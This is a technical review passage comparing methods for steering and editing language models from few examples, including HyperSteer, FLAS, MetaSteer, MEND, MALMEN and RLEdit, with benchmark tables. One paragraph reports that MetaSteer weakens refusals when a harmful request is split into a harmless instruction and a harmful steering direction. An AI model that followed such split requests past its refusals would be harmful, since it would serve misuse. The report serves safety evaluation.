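HyperSteer is more expressive than a constant vector because its vector depends on the user's prompt. It could in principle discourage bullet points except when the user asks for a list. However, the generator for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2 has about as many parameters as the model itself.

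### Scores on new behaviours

Sun and colleagues tested HyperSteer on 500 behaviours from its training set, with new user prompts, and on 500 behaviours it was not trained on. For the new behaviours, HyperSteer received only a description of each. The other fitted methods in the table learned each behaviour from its own 72 examples, so they have no scores on the new behaviours.

| Method | 2B model, new behaviours | 2B model, training behaviours | 9B model, new behaviours | 9B model, training behaviours |
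|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.762 | 0.731 | 1.091 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.608 | 0.742 | 0.934 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, user's prompt supplied as text | 0.480 | 0.547 | 0.760 | 0.842 |
| HyperSteer, without the user's prompt | 0.373 | 0.512 | 0.633 | 0.751 |
| ReFT-r1 | – | 0.509 | – | 0.630 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.722 | – | 0.777 |
| LoRA | – | 0.641 | – | 0.602 |
| Difference of means | – | 0.178 | – | 0.322 |

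ReFT-r1 is the best trained vector from AxBench, and LoReFT trains a low-rank change to the activations. HyperSteer scored higher on new behaviours than ReFT-r1 did on behaviours for which it had 72 examples. The scores were 0.608 and 0.509 on the smaller model, and 0.934 and 0.630 on the larger one. Prompting scored nearly the same on both sets of behaviours, so the difference between the sets explains little of the gap.

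Prompting, which like HyperSteer needs only a description, scored higher than HyperSteer on new behaviours with both models. On the smaller model, LoReFT and LoRA fitted to 72 examples also did better than HyperSteer did without any.

The result also depends on a very large training set. Sun and colleagues trained versions on 9, 500, 1,862, 5,458 and 15,571 steering prompts. Scores on new behaviours rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of prompts, and HyperSteer outscored ReFT-r1 when trained on the full set. Each added behaviour also came with 72 more examples, so the total grew from 648 to about 1.1 million. These results therefore don't show whether the variety of behaviours or the number of examples matters more.

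Training the generator on a short list of behaviours also takes more computation than training a separate vector for each. Sun and colleagues measured the computation HyperSteer needs to match ReFT-r1's loss on ten behaviours from the training set. Their fitted curve suggests that HyperSteer needs less computation per behaviour than separate ReFT-r1 vectors once the list exceeds about 280 behaviours. With 50 behaviours, it needs about twice as much.

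### What a constant vector gains from pooling

The version of HyperSteer that ignores the user's prompt gives a cleaner test of pooling. It outputs one constant vector per behaviour, as ReFT-r1 does. Both methods had 72 positive examples of each behaviour in the training set.

The pooled version scores about the same as separate vectors on the smaller model (0.512 versus 0.509) and higher on the larger one (0.751 versus 0.630). Letting the vector depend on the user's prompt adds another 0.230 on the smaller model and 0.340 on the larger. Most of HyperSteer's advantage over ReFT-r1 therefore comes from this more expressive intervention rather than from sharing examples. The comparison is imperfect because the generator also sees the description and ReFT-r1 also trains on negative examples. With 72 examples per behaviour, there may also have been little noise for pooling to remove.

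Sun and colleagues also trained the constant-vector version to copy separately fitted ReFT-r1 vectors. On a small test of ten new behaviours, it scored 0.375 when trained this way and 0.340 when trained on the example responses. A team with a library of steering vectors could therefore train a generator from the vectors alone, though vectors fitted to five pairs each would be much noisier than the ones used here.

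The vectors generated for different behaviours have a good deal in common. Across ten new behaviours, their average similarity was about 0.59 with the full HyperSteer and about 0.29 with the version that ignores the user's prompt. Sun and colleagues attribute the higher figure to shared wording and meaning across prompts. Another possible explanation is that every AxBench behaviour asks for the same kind of digression. The instructions for writing the example responses call for elements of the concept even if the result is "not fully coherent". A generator could learn this tendency from all the behaviours and then adjust it for the topic. The behaviours on the team's list don't share a tendency like this, since "warmer" and "no bullet points" hardly overlap.

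### FLAS, which moves the activations in several steps

A later system scores higher than HyperSteer with a much smaller generator. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replaced the single vector with a series of small moves. Their method, FLAS, trains a network $v_\theta$ that takes the current activation $h$, the time and the description $c$, and outputs the direction of the next move. For $k=0,1,\dots,N-1$ in turn, the program updates

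$$h\ \leftarrow\ h+\tau\,v_\theta(h,\,k\tau,\,c),\qquad \tau=T/N$$

The number of steps $N$ is three, and $T$ sets the strength. The direction given by $v_\theta$ depends on the activation, so it can change between steps and between tokens. If it were always the same for a behaviour, the result would be an ordinary steering vector with multiplier $T$.

Trained on about 16,000 behaviours, FLAS scored 1.015 on new behaviours with the smaller Gemma-2 model and 1.113 with the larger. It beat prompting by 0.253 on the smaller model but by only 0.022 on the larger. It did almost as well on new behaviours as on the training behaviours, which scored 1.025 on the smaller model and 1.185 on the larger.

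FLAS also needs many training behaviours. Jin and colleagues trained it on as few as 9 behaviours, and on 500, about 1,900, about 5,500 and about 16,000. Scores on new behaviours rose with each increase, and FLAS began to outperform prompting somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training behaviours. These results give no reason to think that 50 would be enough.

Their ablations, all on the smaller model, show how much each part contributes:

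| Version of FLAS | Score on new behaviours |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1.015 |
| Network started from random weights | 0.968 |
| No penalty for similar directions | 0.932 |
| One step instead of three | 0.837 |
| No access to the description | 0.109 |

The penalty in the third row discourages the network from producing similar directions for different behaviours. Removing it worsens the result by 0.083, which suggests that a shared network tends to make the directions too similar unless something counteracts this.

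Even with a single step, FLAS scores well above HyperSteer's 0.608. Its network has 97.6 million parameters and HyperSteer's has more than 26 times as many, so a very large generator is evidently unnecessary. Pretraining still contributes in the version with random weights, because FLAS encodes the description with the base model's frozen embeddings and first two layers.

### MetaSteer and the concept in the prompt

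In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) train one rank-16 LoRA adapter on examples of thousands of behaviours and apply it unchanged to new ones, without a generator. The adapter modifies the query, key, value and output matrices in the attention part of every layer.

The training method is direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred response $y^+$ more probable relative to a rejected one $y^-$. For an instruction $x$ and concept $c$, it minimises

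$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,c)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,c)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model with the adapter, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ limits how far the two may diverge.

MetaSteer uses a single adapter for all behaviours, so the prompt has to supply the concept. In both training and testing, the user's message gives the instruction under one heading and describes the concept in words under another. MetaSteer therefore aids prompting by training the model to follow written steering directions more strongly. The adapter is completely pooled across behaviours, and everything specific to a behaviour comes from the prompt.

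The table compares it with the best reference method on each of two benchmarks. On AxBench, that method is prompting. CLaS-Bench tests whether a model answers in a requested language.

| Model | AxBench, prompting | AxBench, MetaSteer | CLaS-Bench, reference | CLaS-Bench, MetaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 1.62 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.32 | 1.55 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.05 | 1.51 | 81.1 | 85.8 |
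| Gemma-2-9B | 1.24 | 1.52 | 94.0 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.35 | 1.57 | 62.6 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.53 | 1.59 | 80.4 | 81.6 |

MetaSteer beat the reference in every row. On the third benchmark, personality traits, the two scored within 0.05 of each other on every model, and both were close to the maximum of 5.

The AxBench figures from Jafari and colleagues are not comparable with those for HyperSteer and FLAS. Jafari and colleagues appear to average each of the three grades across responses before taking the harmonic mean, which reduces the penalty for responses with a zero. Prompting on Gemma-2-2B scores 1.05 in their table and 0.73 to 0.76 in the other two studies.

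On that model, MetaSteer raised the average grade for the concept from 0.74 to 1.42, while the grade for relevance to the question fell from 1.77 to 1.47. A useful control would give the original model the same two headings without the adapter. The published comparison uses a differently worded prompt, so it combines the effects of the adapter and the wording.

Like the team's data, the training data have few pairs per behaviour, but they cover many more behaviours. The Gemma models' data set has 61,857 pairs for 11,779 behaviours, with a median of five pairs each. The Llama and Qwen models' data set covers 15,771 behaviours, with a median of ten pairs each. A few pairs per behaviour can therefore train a shared adapter when there are more than 10,000 behaviours. The team has 250 pairs, about 0.4% of the number in the smaller data set.

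The pairs for different behaviours also share a possible flaw, because they could all teach the adapter to write shorter answers. Each instruction has the same rejected response for every concept, and rejected responses are longer on average, with 652 characters compared with 352 for chosen responses in the larger data set.

### Twelve pairs per behaviour

HyperSteer, FLAS and MetaSteer all handle new behaviours from descriptions, so their main results provide little evidence about learning from a few examples. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Its evaluation suite, SteerScope, compares 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models. Each behaviour has 72 contrastive pairs, or 144 labelled rows, since each response is a row.

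In the low-data test, they trained every method on 24 rows per behaviour (about 12 pairs) and repeated this with five different subsets. They measured the gain in the AxBench-style score over the unsteered model, averaged over 50 behaviours. The full-data columns below come from a separate test, on English prompts, of methods trained on all 144 rows.

| Method | Shares training across behaviours | 2B, 24 rows | 2B, full data | 9B, 24 rows | 9B, full data |
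|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | no | 0.785 | 0.844 | 1.062 | 1.028 |
| A-PSR | no | 0.628 | 0.947 | 0.914 | 1.180 |
| HyperSteer | yes | 0.251 | 0.584 | 0.714 | 0.913 |
| FLAS | yes | 0.053 | 0.615 | 0.171 | 0.854 |
| LoReFT | no | 0.534 | 0.877 | 0.587 | 0.917 |
| LoRA | no | 0.392 | 0.798 | 0.095 | 0.690 |
| Difference of means | no | 0.027 | 0.219 | 0.209 | 0.346 |

Prompting uses no training examples, so each model's two prompting scores would be equal if the tests were equivalent. They differ by 3% to 7%, so the columns can be compared, but only roughly.

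On the larger model, the results favour pooling. HyperSteer with 24 rows gained 0.714, more than any method that learned only from a behaviour's own 24 rows and slightly more than LoRA with full data, which gained 0.690. But LoReFT with full data, the best of the separately fitted methods, reached 0.917.

On the smaller model, HyperSteer gained less than half as much as LoReFT, and also less than LoRA. FLAS did poorly on both models, even though it shares its network across behaviours. A-PSR and prompting, which are fitted or written separately for each behaviour, beat HyperSteer on both models.

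A-PSR is the all-layer version of the method from *Steer Like the LLM*. It learns to reproduce a prompt's effect on the model's activations. For each behaviour, it fits a direction at every layer, together with a gate that sets the strength at each token from the activation there. In SteerScope, a language model writes the prompt from the concept's description, so A-PSR benefits from that description, but it uses no information from other behaviours. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that prompting remains stronger on a test of complex formatting instructions, because a single direction per layer cannot represent them.

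The number of behaviours HyperSteer was trained on matters for interpreting these results. SteerScope's appendix lists 50 behaviours for every method except full fine-tuning, which uses 20. It also lists HyperSteer as trained jointly across concepts, but Yang and colleagues do not specify whether this joint training covered only those 50 behaviours or all 500 in the main data set.

If the training covered only 50 behaviours, the generator learned from 1,200 rows in total. The experiment would then closely match the team's situation, with the same number of behaviours and about twice as many pairs for each. The pooled methods would have had their data cut sixtyfold, from 500 behaviours with 144 rows each to 50 with 24, compared with a sixfold cut, from 144 rows to 24, for a method fitted separately to each behaviour. That would make HyperSteer's result on the larger model quite strong and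 the collapse of FLAS less surprising. If the generator still trained on all 500 behaviours, it had 12,000 rows, and the result is less informative about a list of 50.

Yang and colleagues also tried 6 and 12 rows per behaviour, or about three and six pairs. On the larger model, HyperSteer and difference-of-means vectors kept a relatively large share of their full-data gain with this little data, though that gain was small for difference-of-means vectors. LoRA, ReFT-r1, A-PSR and FLAS needed more data.

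On the smaller model, pooling made the result depend less on which examples the team happened to write, as expected, but only slightly. The standard deviation of a behaviour's gain across the five subsets averaged 0.092 with HyperSteer, 0.124 with LoReFT and 0.100 with LoRA. Relative to the average gain, however, HyperSteer varied most, by 37% compared with 23% for LoReFT and 25% for LoRA.

### Settings that affect the comparison

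LoRA's low score on the larger model may be partly due to its learning rate, which was 0.005, more than five times its rate on the smaller model and more than twelve times LoReFT's. LoRA's gain fell from 0.392 on the smaller model to 0.095 on the larger, while nearly every other strong method improved.

The number of training updates also differs between methods. LoRA processes 36 responses per update and goes through its data 24 times. If half of the 24 rows are positive examples and the settings stayed the same, it makes about 24 updates per behaviour. With 50 behaviours, HyperSteer would make about 500. LoReFT also gets about 24 updates and does much better than LoRA, so too little training explains at most part of LoRA's weaker performance. But a pooled method can gain just by training for longer, and an experiment on sharing has to rule this out.

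All methods with an adjustable strength also use one strength for all behaviours, chosen from results with full data. This favours HyperSteer, which can learn a suitable length for each vector. The difference-of-means method does not learn lengths, and AxBench originally tuned its strength separately for each concept.

The judge is another source of error. In AxBench's check, people's ratings of steered responses had a correlation of 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with the ratings of GPT-4o-mini, the language model that grades the responses, so the judge is about as reliable as one human rater. In the HyperSteer study, though, GPT-4o-mini also wrote the training responses. Sun and colleagues found that these worked better than responses from Gemma-2 and suggest that the judge may score its own style higher. SteerScope avoids this overlap because a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote its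 pairs.

### Side effects and other languages

HyperSteer and FLAS damage the rest of the answer more than prompting does. The table shows results on English prompts after training on the full data. The second and third pairs of columns show how far the judge's grades fell, on a scale of 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept grade, 2B / 9B | Loss of relevance, 2B / 9B | Loss of fluency, 2B / 9B | Overall gain kept in other languages, 2B / 9B |
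|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.08 | 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.04 | 100% / 95% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.41 | 0.48 / 0.20 | 0.07 / 0.10 | 92% / 96% |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 0.82 | 0.30 / 0.19 | 0.03 / 0.11 | 92% / 94% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 / 1.23 | 0.42 / 0.39 | 0.04 / 0.13 | 79% / 80% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 1.25 | 0.34 / 0.44 | 0.16 / 0.09 | 57% / 76% |
| FLAS | 1.06 / 1.15 | 0.67 / 0.41 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 43% / 70% |

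On the larger model, HyperSteer makes outputs express the concept somewhat more strongly than prompting does, but it reduces their relevance by over ten times as much. No steering method in SteerScope expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects, as scored by a composite of eleven measures that include mathematics, social bias and refusal.

The last column shows how much of the overall gain remained when the user's prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. HyperSteer and FLAS kept less of their gain than prompting, LoRA and LoReFT. HyperSteer's concept gain carried over completely, but it lost relevance and fluency. On the smaller model, its relevance fell by about 0.72 in the other languages, compared with 0.34 in English. FLAS also lost some of its concept gain on the smaller model, with 0.47 compared with 1.06 in English.

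Poor transfer to other languages is not specific to pooling. RePS, which fits each behaviour separately from preferences, kept 57% and 76%, the same as HyperSteer, whose shared generator learned from English prompts.

A different risk with MetaSteer is that it can weaken refusals in some contexts. Jafari and colleagues found this when they split 100 harmful requests into a harmless instruction and a harmful steering direction. For the team, an adapter that follows written directions more readily could undermine the rule against giving drug doses if users can write the directions. With the adapter in place, scores on a broad knowledge test changed by at most 0.55 points on the six main models, but the questions included no steering direction, so the scores do not measure the effects of steering.

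### Separating pooling from language and pretraining

HyperSteer and FLAS both use examples from other behaviours, a description in ordinary language, and a network that starts with pretrained weights. Any of these could explain a good score with little data.

The description matters. On the larger model, the four highest gains with 24 rows all came from methods that use it: A-PSR, HyperSteer and two forms of prompting. Of these, only HyperSteer shares training across behaviours. Removing the description from FLAS also removes the network's only information about which behaviour to produce, so it doesn't measure how much the description's meaning helps. An arbitrary label would identify each behaviour without explaining it. In the experiments on national cultures, labels worked as well as descriptions for countries in the training set.

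Pretrained weights in the generator seem to matter less, at least with ample training data. In a small test of HyperSteer on ten new behaviours, starting from random weights lowered the score from 0.623 to 0.582. The drop for FLAS was similar. Pretraining probably matters much more with only 50 behaviours, since a network cannot learn from 50 short descriptions that "warmer" and "friendlier" are nearly synonyms.

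The evidence for pooling itself comes from the rising scores as behaviours are added, which also reflect more data, and from the constant-vector comparison, which shows a gain on one model out of two. A direct test would train the same generator four times on a list of 50 behaviours, with 12 pairs for each:

| Run | Examples from other behaviours | How the behaviour is identified | Starting weights |
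|---|---|---|---|
| A | none, a separate generator for each behaviour | description | pretrained |
| B | the other 49 behaviours | description | pretrained |
| C | the other 49 behaviours | arbitrary label | pretrained |
| D | the other 49 behaviours | description | random |

Comparing A with B would measure the effect of pooling. Both runs use the same architecture, description and 12 pairs for the target behaviour, but B also trains on the other behaviours' examples. The researchers would tune the number of updates separately for each run, since B has 50 times as much data and could otherwise do better just by training for longer. Comparing B with C would show what the description adds, and comparing B with D would show what pretraining adds.

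SteerScope already contains the data for this experiment. Its 500 behaviours would also let researchers keep 50 targets fixed and raise the number of other behaviours from 0 to 450. Repeating run B with the same total number of pairs spread over fewer or more behaviours would separate the effect of the variety of behaviours from the effect of the number of pairs. The most useful version for the team would use five pairs per behaviour and include LoReFT fitted to all 72 pairs as the standard to match.

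## Experiments with editors trained on many edits

A weight edit often has just one example, such as a question and the answer the model should now give. One example is enough to correct that answer but not to determine which other prompts the change should affect. A learned editor gets this information from past edits. Like the generators of adapters and steering vectors, it is a hypernetwork, but its main input is the gradient from the new example.

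### How MEND turns a gradient into an edit

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, introduced an editor called MEND, which has no connection with the MEND that compresses examples into a prefix. MEND starts from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning on the new example would use. For a weight matrix $W$, this gradient is a sum with one term per token:

$$\nabla_W L=\sum_i \delta_i u_i^{\top}$$

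Here $u_i$ is the layer's input at token $i$, and $\delta_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. Each term has rank one, so for a square matrix of width $d = 4{,}096$, two vectors with 8,192 numbers in total describe all 16.8 million entries of the term. A learned editor is practical because it can work with these vectors instead of the full gradient. Even a linear map from the full gradient to a rank-one update would need $2d^3$ parameters, or about 137 billion at this width.

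A small network takes $u_i$ and $\delta_i$ and outputs two new vectors, $\tilde u_i$ and $\tilde\delta_i$. The edit is then

$$\tilde W=W-\alpha\sum_i\tilde\delta_i\tilde u_i^{\top}$$

with a learned step size $\alpha$ for each layer. The network starts as the identity function, so an untrained editor takes an ordinary gradient step.

To train the editor, Mitchell and colleagues repeat these steps over a large collection of edits:

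1. Draw an edit, a rephrasing $x'$ of its question with the desired answer $y'$, and an unrelated input $x_{\text{loc}}$.
2. Apply the edit to the original weights.
3. Compute the loss
$$-0.1\,\log p_{\tilde W}(y'\mid x')+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_W(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\|\,p_{\tilde W}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}})\big)$$
4. Adjust the editor to reduce this loss, and discard the edited weights.

The first term rewards the right answer to the rephrased question, and the second penalises any change in the output for the unrelated input.

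MEND learns to turn a gradient into a better update, whereas MAML learns a better starting point. All edits share MEND's map from gradient to update, but the content of each edit comes from its own example. Knowing the name of Britain's prime minister doesn't help predict which team a footballer plays for, so moving one edit toward the average of the others would be useless. The edits do share how widely a correction should apply. At a single token, the edit changes the layer's output for a new input $x$ in proportion to $\tilde u\cdot x$. The editor can therefore learn to keep the parts of $u$ that rephrasings share and suppress those that unrelated questions also contain.

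MEND's edit success, the average accuracy over the edited inputs and their variants, was between 0.81 and 0.89 on four models with 2.7 to 11 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on each edit alone scored 0.55 and 0.80 on the two GPT-style models, and 0.58 and 0.87 on the two T5 models. The benefit of learning from other edits therefore ranged from large to almost nothing.

MEND's training data also did not make clear how far an edit should extend. After an edit to the name of Mexico's president, one model gave the same name for the vice president. Mitchell and colleagues attribute such errors to training examples of unrelated inputs that were too easy. These examples were random questions, so training did not require the editor to distinguish a president from a vice president.

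### Combining many edits at once

MEND combines several edits by adding their updates. On BART-base, success fell from 0.98 for one edit to 0.89 for 25 and 0.67 for 125. Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, attribute this weakness to interference between the updates. Suppose two edits have unit-length input vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$ with an inner product of 0.5, and updates $d_1u_1^{\top}$ and $d_2u_2^{\top}$. The sum of the updates changes the output for $u_1$ by $d_1+0.5\,d_2$ instead of $d_1$.

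Their editor, MALMEN, looks for a single update $S$ that has the intended effect on every input. It collects the inputs as the columns of a matrix $U$ and the intended changes in output, $d_j=S_ju_j$, as the columns of $D$. Here $S_j$ is the update that the editor produces for input $j$. MALMEN then solves

$$\min_S\ \lVert SU-D\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert S\rVert^2,\qquad S^{*}=DU^{\top}(UU^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

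With one input and $\lambda$ close to zero, this reduces to the formula for a direct weight edit. With the two overlapping inputs, it produces $d_1$ and $d_2$ almost exactly.

For 512 simultaneous edits to GPT-2, the least-squares solution raised success from 52.2% to 99.7%. On GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, MALMEN made 8,192 edits with 99.7% success on the original questions and 92.8% on rephrasings. It still failed to reverse facts, so a model edited to give Paris as the capital of France would not necessarily output "France" when asked which country has Paris as its capital.

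Least squares cannot combine edits that require opposite changes for the same input, as "warmer" and "drier" might. The team would have to store such edits separately and load the one it needed.

### One editor for several kinds of edit

An editor trained on one kind of edit may fail on another. *InstructEdit* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) tested editors on ZsRE, a set of factual questions. An editor trained on ZsRE made 96.6% of new ZsRE edits successfully. The success rate on ZsRE was 40.3% for an editor trained to replace known facts with false ones, and 10.2% for an editor trained on recently added facts.

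InstructEdit keeps MEND's design but puts a written description of the kind of edit before each input. The description affects the gradient, which gives the editor information about the kind of edit. Zhang and colleagues left ZsRE out of training and used it to test the editor. They trained the editor on the two other kinds of factual edit and on ConvSent, a task that changes how positive or negative a chatbot sounds about a topic.

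On GPT2-XL, InstructEdit succeeded on 82.8% of ZsRE edits, compared with 40.8% for MEND trained on the same mixture. On the larger LLaMA-2, InstructEdit succeeded on 76.6% and MEND on 77.0%. Descriptions therefore helped only GPT2-XL, perhaps because LLaMA-2's gradients already distinguished the kinds of edit well enough. ZsRE is also a fairly easy test of transfer, since it consists of factual questions with short answers, like two of the three training sets.

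In a separate analysis, reducing the share of ConvSent examples in the training data to balance the kinds of edit raised success on unseen tasks from 18.2% to 25.6%. Zhang and colleagues found that the unbalanced data led to gradients of very different sizes for different tasks.

### Thousands of edits in sequence

Developers usually correct a model repeatedly over time. In *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report that previous learned editors tend to fail after about 100 edits in sequence. They attribute this to how the editors are trained, which always starts from the original model. Each edit changes the model's weights, so later gradients come from a model that differs from the one the editor was trained on.

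That explanation may be incomplete. When Li and colleagues retrained MALMEN before each new round of edits to Llama-3-8B, its success rate after 8,000 ZsRE edits rose only from 9.9% to 12.2%. Retraining gives the editor up-to-date gradients, but it doesn't undo the damage that later edits do to earlier ones.

Their own editor, RLEdit, trains on whole sequences. If $W_t$ is the model after edit $t$, $\Delta_t$ is that edit's update and $\ell_i$ is a MEND-style loss for edit $i$, training minimises

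$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\sum_{i=t-k}^{t}\mu^{t-i}\,\ell_i(W_t)+\eta\lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2\right]$$

The inner sum covers the current edit and the previous $k$, with less weight on older ones because $\mu$ is below 1. The last term keeps each update small. The editor thus learns to make changes that later edits don't undo.

*HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added a second network that chooses which layers to change for each edit. The paper also made the test harder by applying 8,000 edits one at a time, while Li and colleagues had applied them in batches of 20. The table shows results on ZsRE for Llama-3-8B, all measured after the last edit. AlphaEdit is a strong method that computes updates directly, without training an editor on other edits.

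| Method | Learned from other edits | Success, batches of 20 (%) | Success, one at a time (%) | Accuracy on unrelated questions, one at a time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | – | – | 36.6 | 38.6 |
| MEND | yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MALMEN | yes | 9.9 | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| AlphaEdit | no | 86.8 | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| RLEdit | yes | 89.4 | 81.4 | 42.7 |
| HiEdit | yes | – | 82.1 | 48.4 |

RLEdit beats AlphaEdit by less than three points on this model when edits are made in batches, but when they are made one at a time, RLEdit keeps most of its success while AlphaEdit does worse than the unedited model. Learning from other edits therefore seems most valuable for finding changes that don't interfere with each other, which an editor can't learn from a single example. RLEdit is also faster, taking 0.22 seconds per edit in the batch test, including training the editor, compared with 6.2 seconds for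 AlphaEdit.

HiEdit's choice of layers mainly protects other knowledge. When Wang and colleagues trained and edited with randomly chosen layers instead, success was still 80.1%, but accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 48.4% to 33.6%.

### Tests with freely written answers

Most of these success rates were measured with teacher forcing, a lenient test in which the model predicts each token of the target answer after seeing the correct earlier tokens. The test ends where the target ends. A model that gets the first of four tokens wrong can still score 75%, though its own answer would have started with the mistake and might have continued differently.

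In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) repeated such tests under conditions closer to ordinary use. They put task instructions before the question, let the model write until it stopped on its own, and had a language model judge the answer. The table compares MEND with fine-tuning on each edit alone and with ROME, which computes each edit directly. QAEdit is their new set of everyday factual questions, restricted here to those the model had answered wrongly. Each edit starts from the original model.

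| Model and method | ZsRE, lenient → realistic | QAEdit, lenient → realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, MEND | 0.967 → 0.288 | 0.942 → 0.333 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuning | 1.000 → 0.562 | 1.000 → 0.611 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ROME | 0.964 → 0.741 | 0.955 → 0.585 |
| Mistral-7B, MEND | 0.977 → 0.719 | 0.903 → 0.544 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuning | 1.000 → 0.441 | 1.000 → 0.562 |
| Mistral-7B, ROME | 0.757 → 0.608 | 0.845 → 0.555 |

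Every method scored well below its earlier success rate. MEND still did best on Mistral with ZsRE, but on QAEdit it did no better with either model than fine-tuning on one example. After 1,000 sequential edits, MEND scored zero on both models, even in the lenient test.

Yang and colleagues changed the conditions one by one to find the cause. For ROME on Llama-3-8B, the score was 0.985 in the lenient test and 0.930 with instructions added. It fell to 0.851 when the model had to continue from its own tokens, and to 0.783 when the judge replaced token matching. Letting the model decide when to stop caused the largest drop, to 0.556. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false.

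The gap between teacher-forced and free-generation scores persists in newer work. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) edited Llama-3.1-8B one fact at a time. On one dataset, AlphaEdit scored 0.912 with teacher forcing and 0.604 with free generation, while their method, GLIME, scored 0.937 and 0.830. GLIME trains on ordinary preference pairs alongside the edits, which helps the model keep writing normally, but it isn't a learned editor.

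The ZsRE scores for HiEdit also count correct tokens in the target answer, and RLEdit uses similar measures, so both results probably overstate accuracy on freely written answers. In the GLIME study, AlphaEdit kept about 61% of its ZsRE score under free generation. If RLEdit kept the same share, its 89.4% would become about 55%. HiEdit's success on CounterFact, a set of false replacement facts, also fell from 66.5% to 31.7% when Wang and colleagues required every target token to be correct.

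### From facts to tone and refusal

ConvSent provides some evidence that a learned editor can change a model's conduct, in this case by shifting the tone of its answers about a topic, at least modestly. On GPT2-XL, the unedited model scored 40.7, MEND 54.7 and InstructEdit 65.4. But ConvSent was part of the training mixture, so the result does not show that an editor trained only on facts can change tone. The topic also gives each edit a clear boundary, since a change about bananas should not affect answers about trains.

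Many of the team's behaviours have no such boundary. Suppose the example for refusing to give drug doses is a question about ibuprofen for a child. The example doesn't settle whether the model should also refuse a nurse's question, or questions about a dose for a dog or the caffeine in a cup of coffee. An editor trained on facts has learned to apply a correction to rephrasings of one question and little else, so the edited model would probably refuse the ibuprofen question but still answer one about paracetamol. Training the editor on broader examples could cause the opposite error, as with Mexico's vice president, and make the model refuse harmless questions about medicine.

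To show the editor where each training behaviour ends, the team would have to add to every past edit varied prompts that the change should affect and similar prompts that it should not, such as a question about how ibuprofen works. The prompts that should not be affected would replace the random unrelated inputs in MEND's loss. From them, the editor would learn how the team usually limits a behaviour, which is the kind of information that 49 other behaviours might supply.

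Tone edits need a different loss. An edit for "warmer" should affect nearly every answer, so there are few unrelated prompts on which to hold the output fixed. MEND's second term penalises any change in wording, so it would work against the edit. The team would want to preserve the facts and advice in an answer while its wording changes, which requires a judge or a separate test of content.

Conduct also depends more on free generation than facts do. A warm reply has to stay warm for several paragraphs and then end, and a refusal that opens correctly can still go on to give the dose it should withhold. Evaluation with teacher forcing would miss failures of both kinds.

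The team also has too little training data. The ZsRE training set used for MALMEN has 244,173 examples, nearly 1,000 times the team's 250 pairs. The team could start from an editor trained on facts and adapt it to conduct, but it should compare the result with ordinary fine-tuning on the same five pairs, because fine-tuning matched or beat MEND on everyday questions.

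## Studies of personal preferences with few choices per person

In research on personal preferences, each person is a separate task, and the examples are that person's choices between a few pairs of responses. As in the small-area problem, there are many people and little data on each. Some of the data come from real people. The setting also resembles the team's hardest case, an editor who can say which of two replies reads better but cannot describe the rule behind the choice.

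These studies fit reward models, which give higher scores to the responses people prefer. With no pooling, each person gets a separate reward model, while with complete pooling, one model predicts everyone's choices.

### A person's taste as a weighted sum

Reward factorisation is a form of partial pooling. It assumes that everyone's taste is a different mixture of the same few base rewards $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$, which a network learns from all the choices together. Person $i$'s reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

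$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

This is the shared-subspace assumption applied to scores instead of steering vectors. Once the base rewards exist, a newcomer needs only $K$ weights.

The Bradley–Terry model turns rewards into choices. Let $\Delta_j$ be the base rewards of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one in comparison $j$. The log-likelihood of a person's $n$ choices is then

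$$\ell(w)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\sigma(w\cdot\Delta_j),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose there are two base rewards, for brevity and warmth, and a new person starts with the average weights (0.5, 0.5). She chooses a reply that scores 2 points higher on brevity and 1 point lower on warmth than the alternative, so $\Delta=(2,-1)$. The model gave this choice a probability of $\sigma(0.5)=0.62$. The gradient is $(1-0.62)\,\Delta$, or about (0.76, −0.38), and a step of size 0.5 moves her weights to (0.88, 0.31). The model would now give the same choice a probability of 0.81. If the initial probability had been 0.95, the step would have been about an eighth as large.

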